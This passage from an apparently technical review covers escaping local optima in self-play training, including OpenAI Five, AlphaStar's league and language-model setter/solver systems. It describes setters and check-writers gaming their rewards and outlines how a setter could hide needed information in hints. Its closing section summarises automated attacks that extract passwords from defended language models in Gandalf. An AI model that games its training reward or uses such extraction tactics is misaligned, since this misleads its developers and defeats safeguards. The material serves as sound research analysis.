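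Pu and colleagues also report a "Grounded Proposer Paradox". When the solver was rewarded for agreement and there was no filter, the Python solver collapsed faster with a setter scored against real outputs than with one scored against its own claims. They suggest that the first setter wrote cleaner tasks, which made it easier for the solver's answers to converge. But they also argue that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, which counts against that explanation. In the small language, the solver paired with the setter scored against real outputs ended with higher accuracy, 38% instead of 18%. The evidence for the paradox is a comparison of learning curves without repeated runs, so the result could be due to chance.

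In a further experiment, the filter let through a fraction ε of the programs that failed its test. At ε = 0.05, the gap between agreement and correctness during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Accuracy was still 65.1% at ε = 0.2 but fell to 0.4% at ε = 0.4. The score on a mixed set of tests was still slightly above its starting level at ε = 0.4, so engineers who watched only that score would have missed the collapse.

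When Pu and colleagues used the strict filter for 150 steps and then switched to ε = 0.05, accuracy at step 500 was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% under the strict filter alone. But the same leak had lowered accuracy by less than one point when it was present from the start. Either a late leak does more harm or results vary a lot between runs.

The strict filter also did not keep the setter useful. Late in training, fewer than 1% of its tasks entered the training pool, and the solver stopped improving once it had used up the stored ones. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the setter's limited ability to invent new problems, but its reward may also have contributed. For example, a program that prints a scrambled number computed from its input would pass the filter because its output is the same every time. The solver could almost never predict that output, so the setter would earn nearly full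 reward for a task that taught the solver nothing.

Self-Guided Self-Play, a theorem-proving method that Bailey and colleagues introduced in 2026, addresses tasks that are valid but pointless. The setter writes conjectures for the solver to prove. According to Pu and colleagues, the setter learned to game its reward, and the remedy was a third role, the Guide, which scores the conjectures for relevance. The score affects the learning updates but does not exclude any conjecture.

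The Guide can in principle reject a pointless conjecture that would pass a test for consistent output. But it is a frozen model, so a setter might learn to produce conjectures that the Guide scores highly, even if they are irrelevant. Liu and colleagues cite a related finding by Ivison (2026) that setters learned to exploit explicit rewards for diversity. Basing the tasks on outside documents worked for longer.

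### Checks that accept everything

A similar problem arises when the second role checks answers instead of setting tasks. *Sci-CoE* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained one language model both to answer science questions and to write checks for the answers, such as comparing the units or working backwards from the result. A separate, fixed model applied each check to each answer. On questions without known answers, an answer's reward was the share of checks it passed, and answers that passed at least 80% counted as correct.

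The basic reward for a check is positive if it accepts every answer that counts as correct and negative if it rejects even one. The size of the reward is the share of the other answers that the check rejects. A check that accepts everything earns zero, which is below the maximum but carries no risk of a negative reward. Suppose a more useful check accepts each answer that counts as correct with probability 0.9, independently. If there are eight such answers, it accepts them all only 43% of the time, so its expected reward is negative. It would need to accept each one more than about 92% of the time to beat the check that accepts everything.

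In a simpler argument, He and colleagues treat the reward as the rate at which answers pass, so a trivial check maximises it. In either version, if every check accepts every answer, all answers get the same reward and the solver has nothing to learn from.

With the basic reward, the model repeatedly wrote similar, overly simple checks, such as checks of an answer's format. Rewards were then added for checks that differed in meaning from one another without straying too far from the average check. The checks became more varied, but average accuracy on three science benchmarks rose only from 44.41% to 44.96%. Even the model with repetitive checks scored above the untrained model's 43.94%, so the exploit's measured effect on accuracy was small. The added rewards also depend on how varied the checks are, not on whether they catch mistakes, so a model could earn them by writing many different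 useless checks.

### Rewarding regret

Liu and colleagues offer a reward that is meant to make both easy and impossible tasks unprofitable. In their system, SPADE, a language model writes a complete environment as a program, together with a hint. The same model then plays the environment with and without the hint. The setter's reward for environment e is

regret(e) = average score with the hint − average score without it.

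Regret is zero if the solver has mastered the task or if the task is impossible, because a hint doesn't change the result. It is also zero, on average, for the test that fails at random, because no hint can change the odds. The reward therefore removes the simplest exploit that Wei and colleagues describe, and it gives the setter no reason to set easy tasks.

Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about an idealised version of this game. It has three main assumptions:

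1. The setter chooses from a finite set of valid environments, each with a fixed hint.
2. With the hint, any solver does as well as the best possible solver does without it.
3. For any solver, some policy can achieve the same scores without hints in every environment.

Under these assumptions, at any equilibrium in which the solver uses a single policy, that policy is optimal in every valid environment without hints.

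The proof starts from the second and third assumptions, which imply that some policy, without hints, does as well as possible in every environment. At equilibrium, the solver must match this policy in every environment the setter uses, or it would gain by switching to it. The setter's regret is therefore zero. If any other environment had positive regret, the setter would gain by always choosing it, so regret at equilibrium is zero in every environment.

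The theorem describes the game's equilibria but does not show that training reaches them. The second assumption is also very strong, since it requires even an untrained solver to play perfectly after reading a hint. In practice, the measured regret was negative for long periods in the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, and Liu and colleagues note that hints can mislead a solver.

### Whether regret removes the exploit or moves it

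The setter writes both the environment and the hint, so it can create regret by putting necessary information only in the hint. Suppose the solver has to answer "red" or "blue", and the correct answer depends on whether the third letter of the instructions is a vowel. The solver would be right about half the time without the hint and always right with it, so the regret is about 0.5, even though the rule is arbitrary and useless elsewhere.

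The theorem does not exclude such tasks. It assumes a finite set of environments, so a solver could eventually learn all the arbitrary rules, but a language model can invent new ones almost endlessly. The theorem also assumes that each environment has a fixed hint, so it does not cover a setter that chooses hints strategically. SPADE's instructions tell the setter not to reveal the exact answer in the hint, and those for single-turn games also require the task to be solvable from what the player sees. But these are only instructions in a prompt, and the regret reward favours breaking them.

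The training reward also gave regret a weight of only 0.4. The other 0.6 went to a bonus for tasks that the solver won between 40% and 60% of the time, with smaller bonuses for some win rates outside that range. This bonus brings back the random-test exploit that pure regret removes, because a task decided by a fair coin would earn nearly all of it against any solver. Such a task would also earn a little from the regret term, because the system replaced negative estimates with zero. With 16 plays each way and wins counted as 1, chance differences alone would give an average regret estimate of about 0.07.

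Some of the setter's output is consistent with moving information into the hints. In one example printed by Liu and colleagues, the solver's average score rose from 0 to 1 with the hint, and they acknowledge that the hint gave away the required pattern almost outright. During training, the share of physics environments that showed the governing formula at the start fell from 25% to 5%. They interpret this as the setter learning to write harder tasks, but a setter that had learned to keep the formula for the hint would produce the same trend.

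The evidence for tunnel vision is clearer. When Liu and colleagues stopped giving the setter outside documents but kept the regret-based reward, the setter produced the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. The measured number of effectively different environments per 100 fell from 68 to 4. The documents had prevented this narrowing when the reward alone did not, which supports Wei and colleagues' advice to base tasks on real material.

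The full system still improved the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, from an average of 50.2 to 58.3 on eight benchmarks, compared with 53.0 for the best fixed set of environments. When the researchers replaced the regret-based reward with one that needed less compute, based on how far the solver's success differed from its recent average, the model reached 55.9, about 70% of the full gain. The smaller models also gained more than five points each, even though their regret estimates were often negative. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from varied tasks of suitable difficulty, and these results do not rule out exploits by the setter.

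A stronger model that took no part in the training could help to check whether the solver could learn to do the highest-regret tasks without the hints. If the stronger model solved most of them without hints, the hints were probably substituting for skills that the solver could learn. If it succeeded only with the hints, the tasks might depend on information that only the hints contained. A rising share of such tasks during training would suggest that the setter was learning to exploit the regret estimate.

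## Tests of ways to avoid or leave a local optimum

A developer who finds an agent stuck on an exploit can change how the agent learns, which opponents it plays, the game or its reward, or the policy it starts from. Large projects usually make several of these changes at once, so a successful agent is weak evidence that any one of them helped. An ablation, which compares results with and without one part of the training system, gives better evidence.

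### More random choices

OpenAI Five's learning objective included an entropy bonus, the policy's entropy multiplied by a coefficient. Berner and colleagues compared several coefficients in early training, using runs of about a week at an eighth of Rerun's batch size. The default, 0.01, worked best. Smaller values slowed learning because the agent explored less, although it still learned with no bonus. Larger values did much worse because the agent's actions were too random.

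Berner and colleagues say the bonus prevents premature convergence to a suboptimal policy. Their comparison shows only that it speeds up early learning, since the slower runs might have caught up later. They also did not have the resources to repeat every run.

The joint plan, in which five heroes must all leave a lane together, shows why the right amount is hard to find. Suppose each hero also receives τ times the entropy of its own choice. With R = 3, the slope of the team's objective becomes

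5[3q⁴ − (1−q)⁴ + τ ln((1−q)/q)].

At τ = 0.2, a team that starts with the trick keeps it, and each hero leaves the lane only about 0.8% of the time. Above about τ = 0.30, the slope is positive until q is almost 1, so the trick is no longer a local optimum. But at τ = 0.3, an agent choosing between two actions whose rewards differ by 0.1 picks the worse one 42% of the time. In a game with thousands of small decisions, that would make the agent play much worse. Lowering the bonus during training, as OpenAI did, lets the agent learn to choose more precisely after it has crossed the valley.

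The bonus can therefore help in case (a), where a better-scoring policy exists but training does not reach it, though not in case (b), where the exploit itself scores best.

### Restarting

A restart discards the habit along with everything else the agent has learned. It helps if the first run ended badly because of chance or its particular history. If a share b of runs reaches the better policy, at least one of n independent runs will reach it with probability 1 − (1−b)ⁿ. In the majority-vote game of Ge and colleagues, 48% of self-play runs from scratch ended at the better action, so five runs would have a 96% chance of at least one success. If only 4% of runs succeeded, it would take 57 runs to have a 90% chance of at least one success.

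The developer must also recognise the successful run. In the majority-vote game, only matches against outsiders would reveal which one it was.

Rerun's victory over OpenAI Five is the most striking evidence that restarting helps, but it was not a controlled comparison. Nikishin and colleagues tested periodic resets with a proper ablation, though not in self-play. Other methods restart routinely. In the general scheme that Zhang and colleagues describe, each round can begin with a newly initialised policy, while the older policies remain as opponents.

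The main objection to training from scratch is the time it takes. Berner and colleagues estimate, in what they call a naive comparison, that doing so after each of about twenty major changes would have taken 40 months instead of 10.

### Past opponents

Researchers in coevolution often use a hall of fame, an archive of strong individuals from earlier generations. Shi, Xie and Li (2025), in *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, tested a related method in which each population keeps a long-lasting reference opponent called a marker. The algorithm scores each candidate against both the marker and the current opponents, and replaces the marker only when a candidate meets set criteria.

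In rock-paper-scissors, an evolutionary algorithm ended much closer to equilibrium with markers than without them, at a distance of 0.0005 instead of 0.088 on a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. In a version of the game with 1,000 moves, the two distances were almost the same (0.0108 with markers and 0.0114 without).

They also used the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Both versions of the algorithm reached the better equilibrium, hunting stag with probabilities of 0.99 and 1.00. PSRO, which adds best responses to a growing population, hunted stag with an average probability of 0.23 over 30 runs. The markers reduced cycling, but the experiment gives no evidence that they help a population leave a poor equilibrium.

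In the 20% of training games that OpenAI Five played against stored versions of itself, it met version i with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^qᵢ. Whenever the current agent won, the system updated that version's quality score qᵢ:

qᵢ ← qᵢ − η/(N pᵢ),

where N is the number of stored versions and η is 0.01. Dividing by pᵢ corrects for how often each version plays. If the current agent beats version i with probability wᵢ, the expected change in its score per pool game is

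pᵢ × wᵢ × (−η/(N pᵢ)) = −ηwᵢ/N.

A stored version's score therefore falls at a rate that depends only on how often the agent beats it. After 20,000 pool games with 100 stored versions, one that always loses becomes about 2.7 times less likely to be chosen as an opponent than one that wins half its games. A version that always wins keeps its score, so its share of the games grows as the other scores fall.

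Berner and colleagues do not report a run without the stored opponents, so there is no direct test of whether those opponents prevented strategy collapse.

The farm-and-fight game shows a limit of any such pool. Suppose 20% of an agent's opponents always fight and the rest are copies of the agent that always farm. Farming then earns 4.2 on average and fighting earns 3.6, so the agent keeps farming. Fighting would earn more only if the constant fighters made up more than half of the opponents.

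A smaller share does make the farming habit easier to leave. If the copies fight with probability q, an opponent fights with probability 0.2 + 0.8q. Fighting is then the better choice when q is above 0.375, instead of 0.5 without the pool. But if the pool contains only past selves that never fought, the probability is 0.8q and q must exceed 0.625, so the habit is harder to leave than in ordinary self-play.

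### AlphaStar's league

One way to get opponents that punish a habit is to train them for that purpose. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, did this for AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for a strategy game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight. They trained a league of twelve agents with three roles:

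- Main agents were the ones meant to play against people. They spent 35% of their games in self-play and 50% against past members of the league. The other 15% were against past main agents they could no longer beat and past main exploiters, or in more self-play if there were none.
- Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents. An exploiter that won fewer than 20% of its games spent half its time on earlier, easier versions.
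- League exploiters trained against all past players, looking for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

The league regularly stored frozen copies of its agents and had created almost 900 players after 44 days. Main exploiters returned to their starting policy each time they added a copy, and league exploiters did so a quarter of the time. These resets let exploiters try new attacks without first unlearning old ones. Vinyals and colleagues describe the resets but do not test the league without them.

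For games against past players, agent A met opponent B with probability

f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C]),

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents C. The usual weighting was f(x) = (1−x)^p, which favours opponents that A rarely beats, and does so more strongly as p grows. Suppose A beats 99 stored players in 95% of games but loses to a single exploiter 80% of the time. Even sampling would make the exploiter A's opponent in 1% of pool games. With p = 2, the exploiter has a weight of 0.64 and the others have a combined weight of about 0.25, so A meets it in 72% of them.

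Training against opponents that always win can also waste time, so exploiters and struggling main agents used f(x) = x(1−x), which favours opponents of similar strength.

Vinyals and colleagues tested the method in a smaller setting, with one map, one of the game's three races and less training. They measured relative strength with Elo ratings, on a scale where a program that never acted scored 0 and the game's built-in "elite" program scored 603. They measured forgetting by the lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training.

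| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions weighted by difficulty | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest, half weighted past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Adding past opponents to self-play raised the rating by only 21 points but greatly reduced forgetting. This result supports using past opponents in case (c), where a strategy works only against familiar opponents. It is much weaker evidence that past opponents help agents discover stronger strategies.

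Exploiters made a larger difference to strength. Main agents reached a rating of 1,540 without them, 1,693 with main exploiters and 1,824 with league exploiters as well. In a comparison of whole leagues, each using its best mixture of players, the score rose from 6% to 35% and then 62%. Each rating was based on 11,000 games, so chance in the games matters little, but chance differences between training runs could still matter. In the full league, each exploiter had as much hardware as a main agent. If the same was true in the ablations, the larger leagues benefited from more computing as well as more varied opponents.

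The exploiters did provide variety. Among the full league's players of one race, Vinyals and colleagues found about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included an exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. Newer main agents mostly beat older ones.

AlphaStar's final ratings were higher than those of 99.8% of ranked human players. But it played under anonymous accounts, so its opponents could not study it and return with a prepared attack. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games do not measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play.

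An exploiter also needs a reward that conflicts with the main agent's. StarCraft meets this condition because one player's win is the other's loss. In the farm-and-fight game, an exploiter with the ordinary reward would earn 5 by farming against a farmer and 4 by fighting, so it would learn to farm too. It would learn to exploit the farmer's habit only if the farmer's reward were subtracted from its own.

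### Cheaper exploiters

Leagues are expensive, and exploiters take longer to find weaknesses as the main agent improves. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, put AlphaStar's training at about 500,000 processor cores and 3,000 accelerators for 44 days. Their exploiter learns faster by using the main agent's own estimates of how well it is doing. After each move that does not end the game, its reward is

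R − αγ max Q(s′, a),

where R is the ordinary reward, γ is the discount factor and Q(s′, a) is the main agent's estimate of its future reward from action a in the next situation. The exploiter therefore earns more for moves that make the main agent's prospects look worse, and does not have to wait for the final result. The weight α sets how much these estimates count.

In Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect 4 and a boxing video game, this exploiter learned faster than a standard one. Bairamian and colleagues also report better results in a league for the commercial fighting game *For Honor*. The two board-game tests used a search program as the opponent. In Connect 4, the program searched only three moves ahead, so its evaluations were often poor. An exploiter that relied entirely on these evaluations failed to learn, but one that gave them a weight of 0.01 did well.

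This shortcut may fail where an exploiter would be most useful. For example, KataGo's network often failed to detect the cyclic attack until just before the capture, so a reward based on the network's estimates would discourage the attack almost until it succeeded. Bairamian and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping the true result in the reward. However, opponents that are occasionally wrong are an easier test than an opponent that misjudges a particular type of position with high confidence.

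### Changing the starting conditions

Starting games from different situations can help an agent reach a distant reward. Suppose an agent must make ten correct choices in a row to score and makes each with probability 0.5. It will score about once in a thousand attempts from the beginning, but once in four if it starts with only two choices left. After learning those last two choices, it can start further back.

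*TiZero* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to train a team of ten football players without human examples. Training had ten levels of difficulty. The first level put the players and ball near the opponent's goal and made the opponents slow. The team moved to the next level when it did well enough. After the last level, it alternated between two kinds of self-play. One used OpenAI's split of 80% latest and 20% older opponents, and the other drew opponents from the whole pool using AlphaStar's weighting with p = 2.

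TiZero's win rate was more than 30% higher than those of earlier systems. But TiZero also had a new learning rule, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the starting positions.

OpenAI Five's training varied each hero's starting gold, speed, strength and other attributes, as well as the choice of heroes and items. Berner and colleagues argue that an agent is more likely to find and stay in a local minimum when its games are repetitive. Their evidence is thin, since no published test shows a clear benefit from either lane assignment or randomising Roshan's health.

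In a comparison of runs with different numbers of heroes, the run with only five did far worse than the others for its first 4,000 versions. Berner and colleagues think that run was probably just unstable, so it is weak evidence that variety helps. The hide-and-seek experiments are better evidence, because agents there reached fewer stages without randomly placed walls.

Varied starts mainly help in case (a), but they can also help in case (c) if they lead copies of the agent into situations they would otherwise avoid. KataGo's developers did this by starting games from positions in cyclic attacks. The added variety also has a drawback. OpenAI's standard item lists were carefully chosen, so a team with random items was probably weaker and gave its opponents less realistic practice.

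### Randomising the reward

A developer can also vary the reward during training. In the farm-and-fight game, suppose a fraction m of the training games subtract the opponent's reward and the agent cannot tell which games they are. The average advantage of fighting is then

(1−m)(2q−1) + 3m.

When nobody fights, the advantage of fighting over farming equals 4m − 1. If m is above one quarter, fighting earns more reward than farming even when everyone else farms, so mutual farming is no longer an equilibrium. However, an agent that can see which reward applies can learn to farm under one and fight under the other.

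OpenAI tried a similar idea and abandoned it. It randomized team spirit, the setting that controls how much agents share rewards, and let the agent see the value. The team hoped to produce both selfish and selfless styles of play. Berner and colleagues say that this did not help, but they publish no comparison to support the claim.

In a comparison of fixed team spirit values during early training, 0 was best at first, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. This supports changing the reward on a schedule, although the runs were too short to test the expectation that full reward sharing would be best in the end.

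Results for random rewards were more favourable in AlphaStar. Its main agents received extra reward for following a strategy from a randomly chosen human game, such as the order in which the player constructed the first 20 buildings and units. Each type of extra reward was active with 25% probability. In the smaller setting, adding these strategies and rewards raised the rating from 1,400 to 1,540. The agent also received a description of the strategy as input, so the ablation does not separate the effect of the rewards from that of the description.

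### Repairing the reward or the code

In case (b), more exploration or a restart only gives training another chance to find the exploit, and new opponents help only if they can make the exploit score less. If they can't, as with the boat that circles for points, the developers have to change the reward or the code so that a different policy scores best.

Even then, a trained agent may keep the habit, because the repair turns case (b) into case (a). Suppose the agent now chooses the correct action once in a thousand decisions, and the repair makes that action better by 1 point. In the two-action example, the probability of choosing it takes about 1,013 time units to reach one half, whereas a new policy that chooses evenly starts at one half. If the correct strategy is a joint plan, a partial repair may leave the agent below the threshold, in which case it will never switch. A repair that removes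 the exploit's entire payoff also removes the threshold, though progress may still be slow.

An experiment on OpenAI Five shows that a trained agent can adapt to a changed reward. Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained to weigh rewards over a horizon of 180 seconds and resumed its training with horizons of up to 12 minutes, keeping 180 seconds as a control. Longer horizons raised the win rate against the original agent, although each further increase helped less. But the researchers did not compare these agents with ones trained from scratch at the new horizons, so behavior learned at 180 seconds may still have limited the improvement.

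### Starting from human play

The initial policy largely determines which strategies an agent will explore. Vinyals and colleagues describe a StarCraft agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it builds aircraft before it knows how to use them, it will do worse, and random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of actions needed to use them well. AlphaStar therefore began by imitating 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. During reinforcement learning, training also penalized it when its action probabilities differed from those of the policy learned by imitation.

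| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| Same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| Same, with sampled human strategies | 1,540 |

Without human games, the agent was weaker than the game's "very easy" program, which scored 418. Every run had the same limited amount of training, so the agent might have improved with more. Reinforcement learning after imitation added only 84 points, and the penalty added another 380. Starting from imitation was apparently not enough, perhaps because the agent soon lost the variety it had learned from people.

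The penalty's effect is easiest to see in a single decision. If h(a) is the probability that a human takes action a and π(a) is the agent's, a common form of the penalty is β Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/h(a)). The policy with the highest reward after the penalty is

π(a) ∝ h(a) e^(r(a)/β),

where r(a) is the reward for action a. Suppose β = 0.2 and people choose a certain action 10% of the time. While the agent is unskilled and the action earns 1 point less than the alternative, the agent still tries it about once in 1,300 decisions. When the agent's skill improves and the action earns 1 point more, it chooses the action 94% of the time.

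If people choose the action only once in a million decisions, the agent will choose it 0.015% of the time, even when it has the same one-point advantage. The penalty therefore preserves known strategies but suppresses new ones. Reducing β would allow more new strategies but would also preserve less exploration.

This bias can be useful in case (b), because the penalty changes which policy scores best. AlphaStar's interface let it select units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a human can. Vinyals and colleagues say it did not seem to exploit this, which they attribute to the human data.

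Human games are not always necessary. As Berner and colleagues note, AlphaGo began with human games, but its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero replaced them with self-play guided by search. Search can find a good sequence of moves before the policy has learned to choose it, but it requires predicting the results of moves, which is much harder in StarCraft than in Go.

### Language models that propose strategies

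A language model can draw on human knowledge without recorded games. In *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025), a language model writes each player's policy as a computer program. The model receives two opposing programs and the result of their match, then writes a new program for one side. It can replace a simple rule with a planning algorithm in one step, without passing through worse policies.

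The researchers' most successful version, Quality-Diversity Self-Play, keeps an archive of programs for each side. A new program joins the archive if it differs enough from those already there. Otherwise, it replaces the program it resembles only if it scores higher. As a control, they also asked the model for new programs without showing it any results.

Dharna and colleagues first tested the methods on Car Tag, in which a fast pursuer that turns slowly chases a slower but more agile evader. Each method produced 250 programs per side. Only the archive method found strong programs for both sides, but the differences between the methods' best programs were not statistically significant. The control also produced a strong pursuer. They suggest that the model's training data included good solutions from textbooks and public code.

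The final tournament included programs written by people but no neural network trained by ordinary self-play, so it did not test whether the new method escapes local optima that trap ordinary self-play.

A second game, Gandalf, gives clearer evidence that feedback helps. An attacking program tries to obtain a password from a language model protected by one of seven levels of defences. The archive method's median win rates over four runs were 70% at levels 3 and 4, 100% at level 5 and 90% at level 6. The control, which was given no results, won 15% at levels 3 and 4 and 0% at levels 5 and 6. Because the defences were fixed, this was a search for attacks rather than self-play.

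No method beat level 7, which combines the defences of levels 3 to 6. Some check the attacker's question and others check the answer. Attacks that disguised the question usually left the password visible in the answer, and attacks that asked for a coded answer were detectable from the question. As with the joint plan, the attacker had to get several parts right at once. The archive held programs that could do each part separately, but the model would have needed the right ones together in its input, and would have had to combine them without breaking any. A newer model might succeed, since this one was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024.

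Dharna and colleagues then reversed the roles and had the model write defences against 18 successful attackers. Within ten rounds, every method, including the control, found defences that stopped them all. But the attackers could not adapt, so the test does not show whether the defences would survive new attacks.
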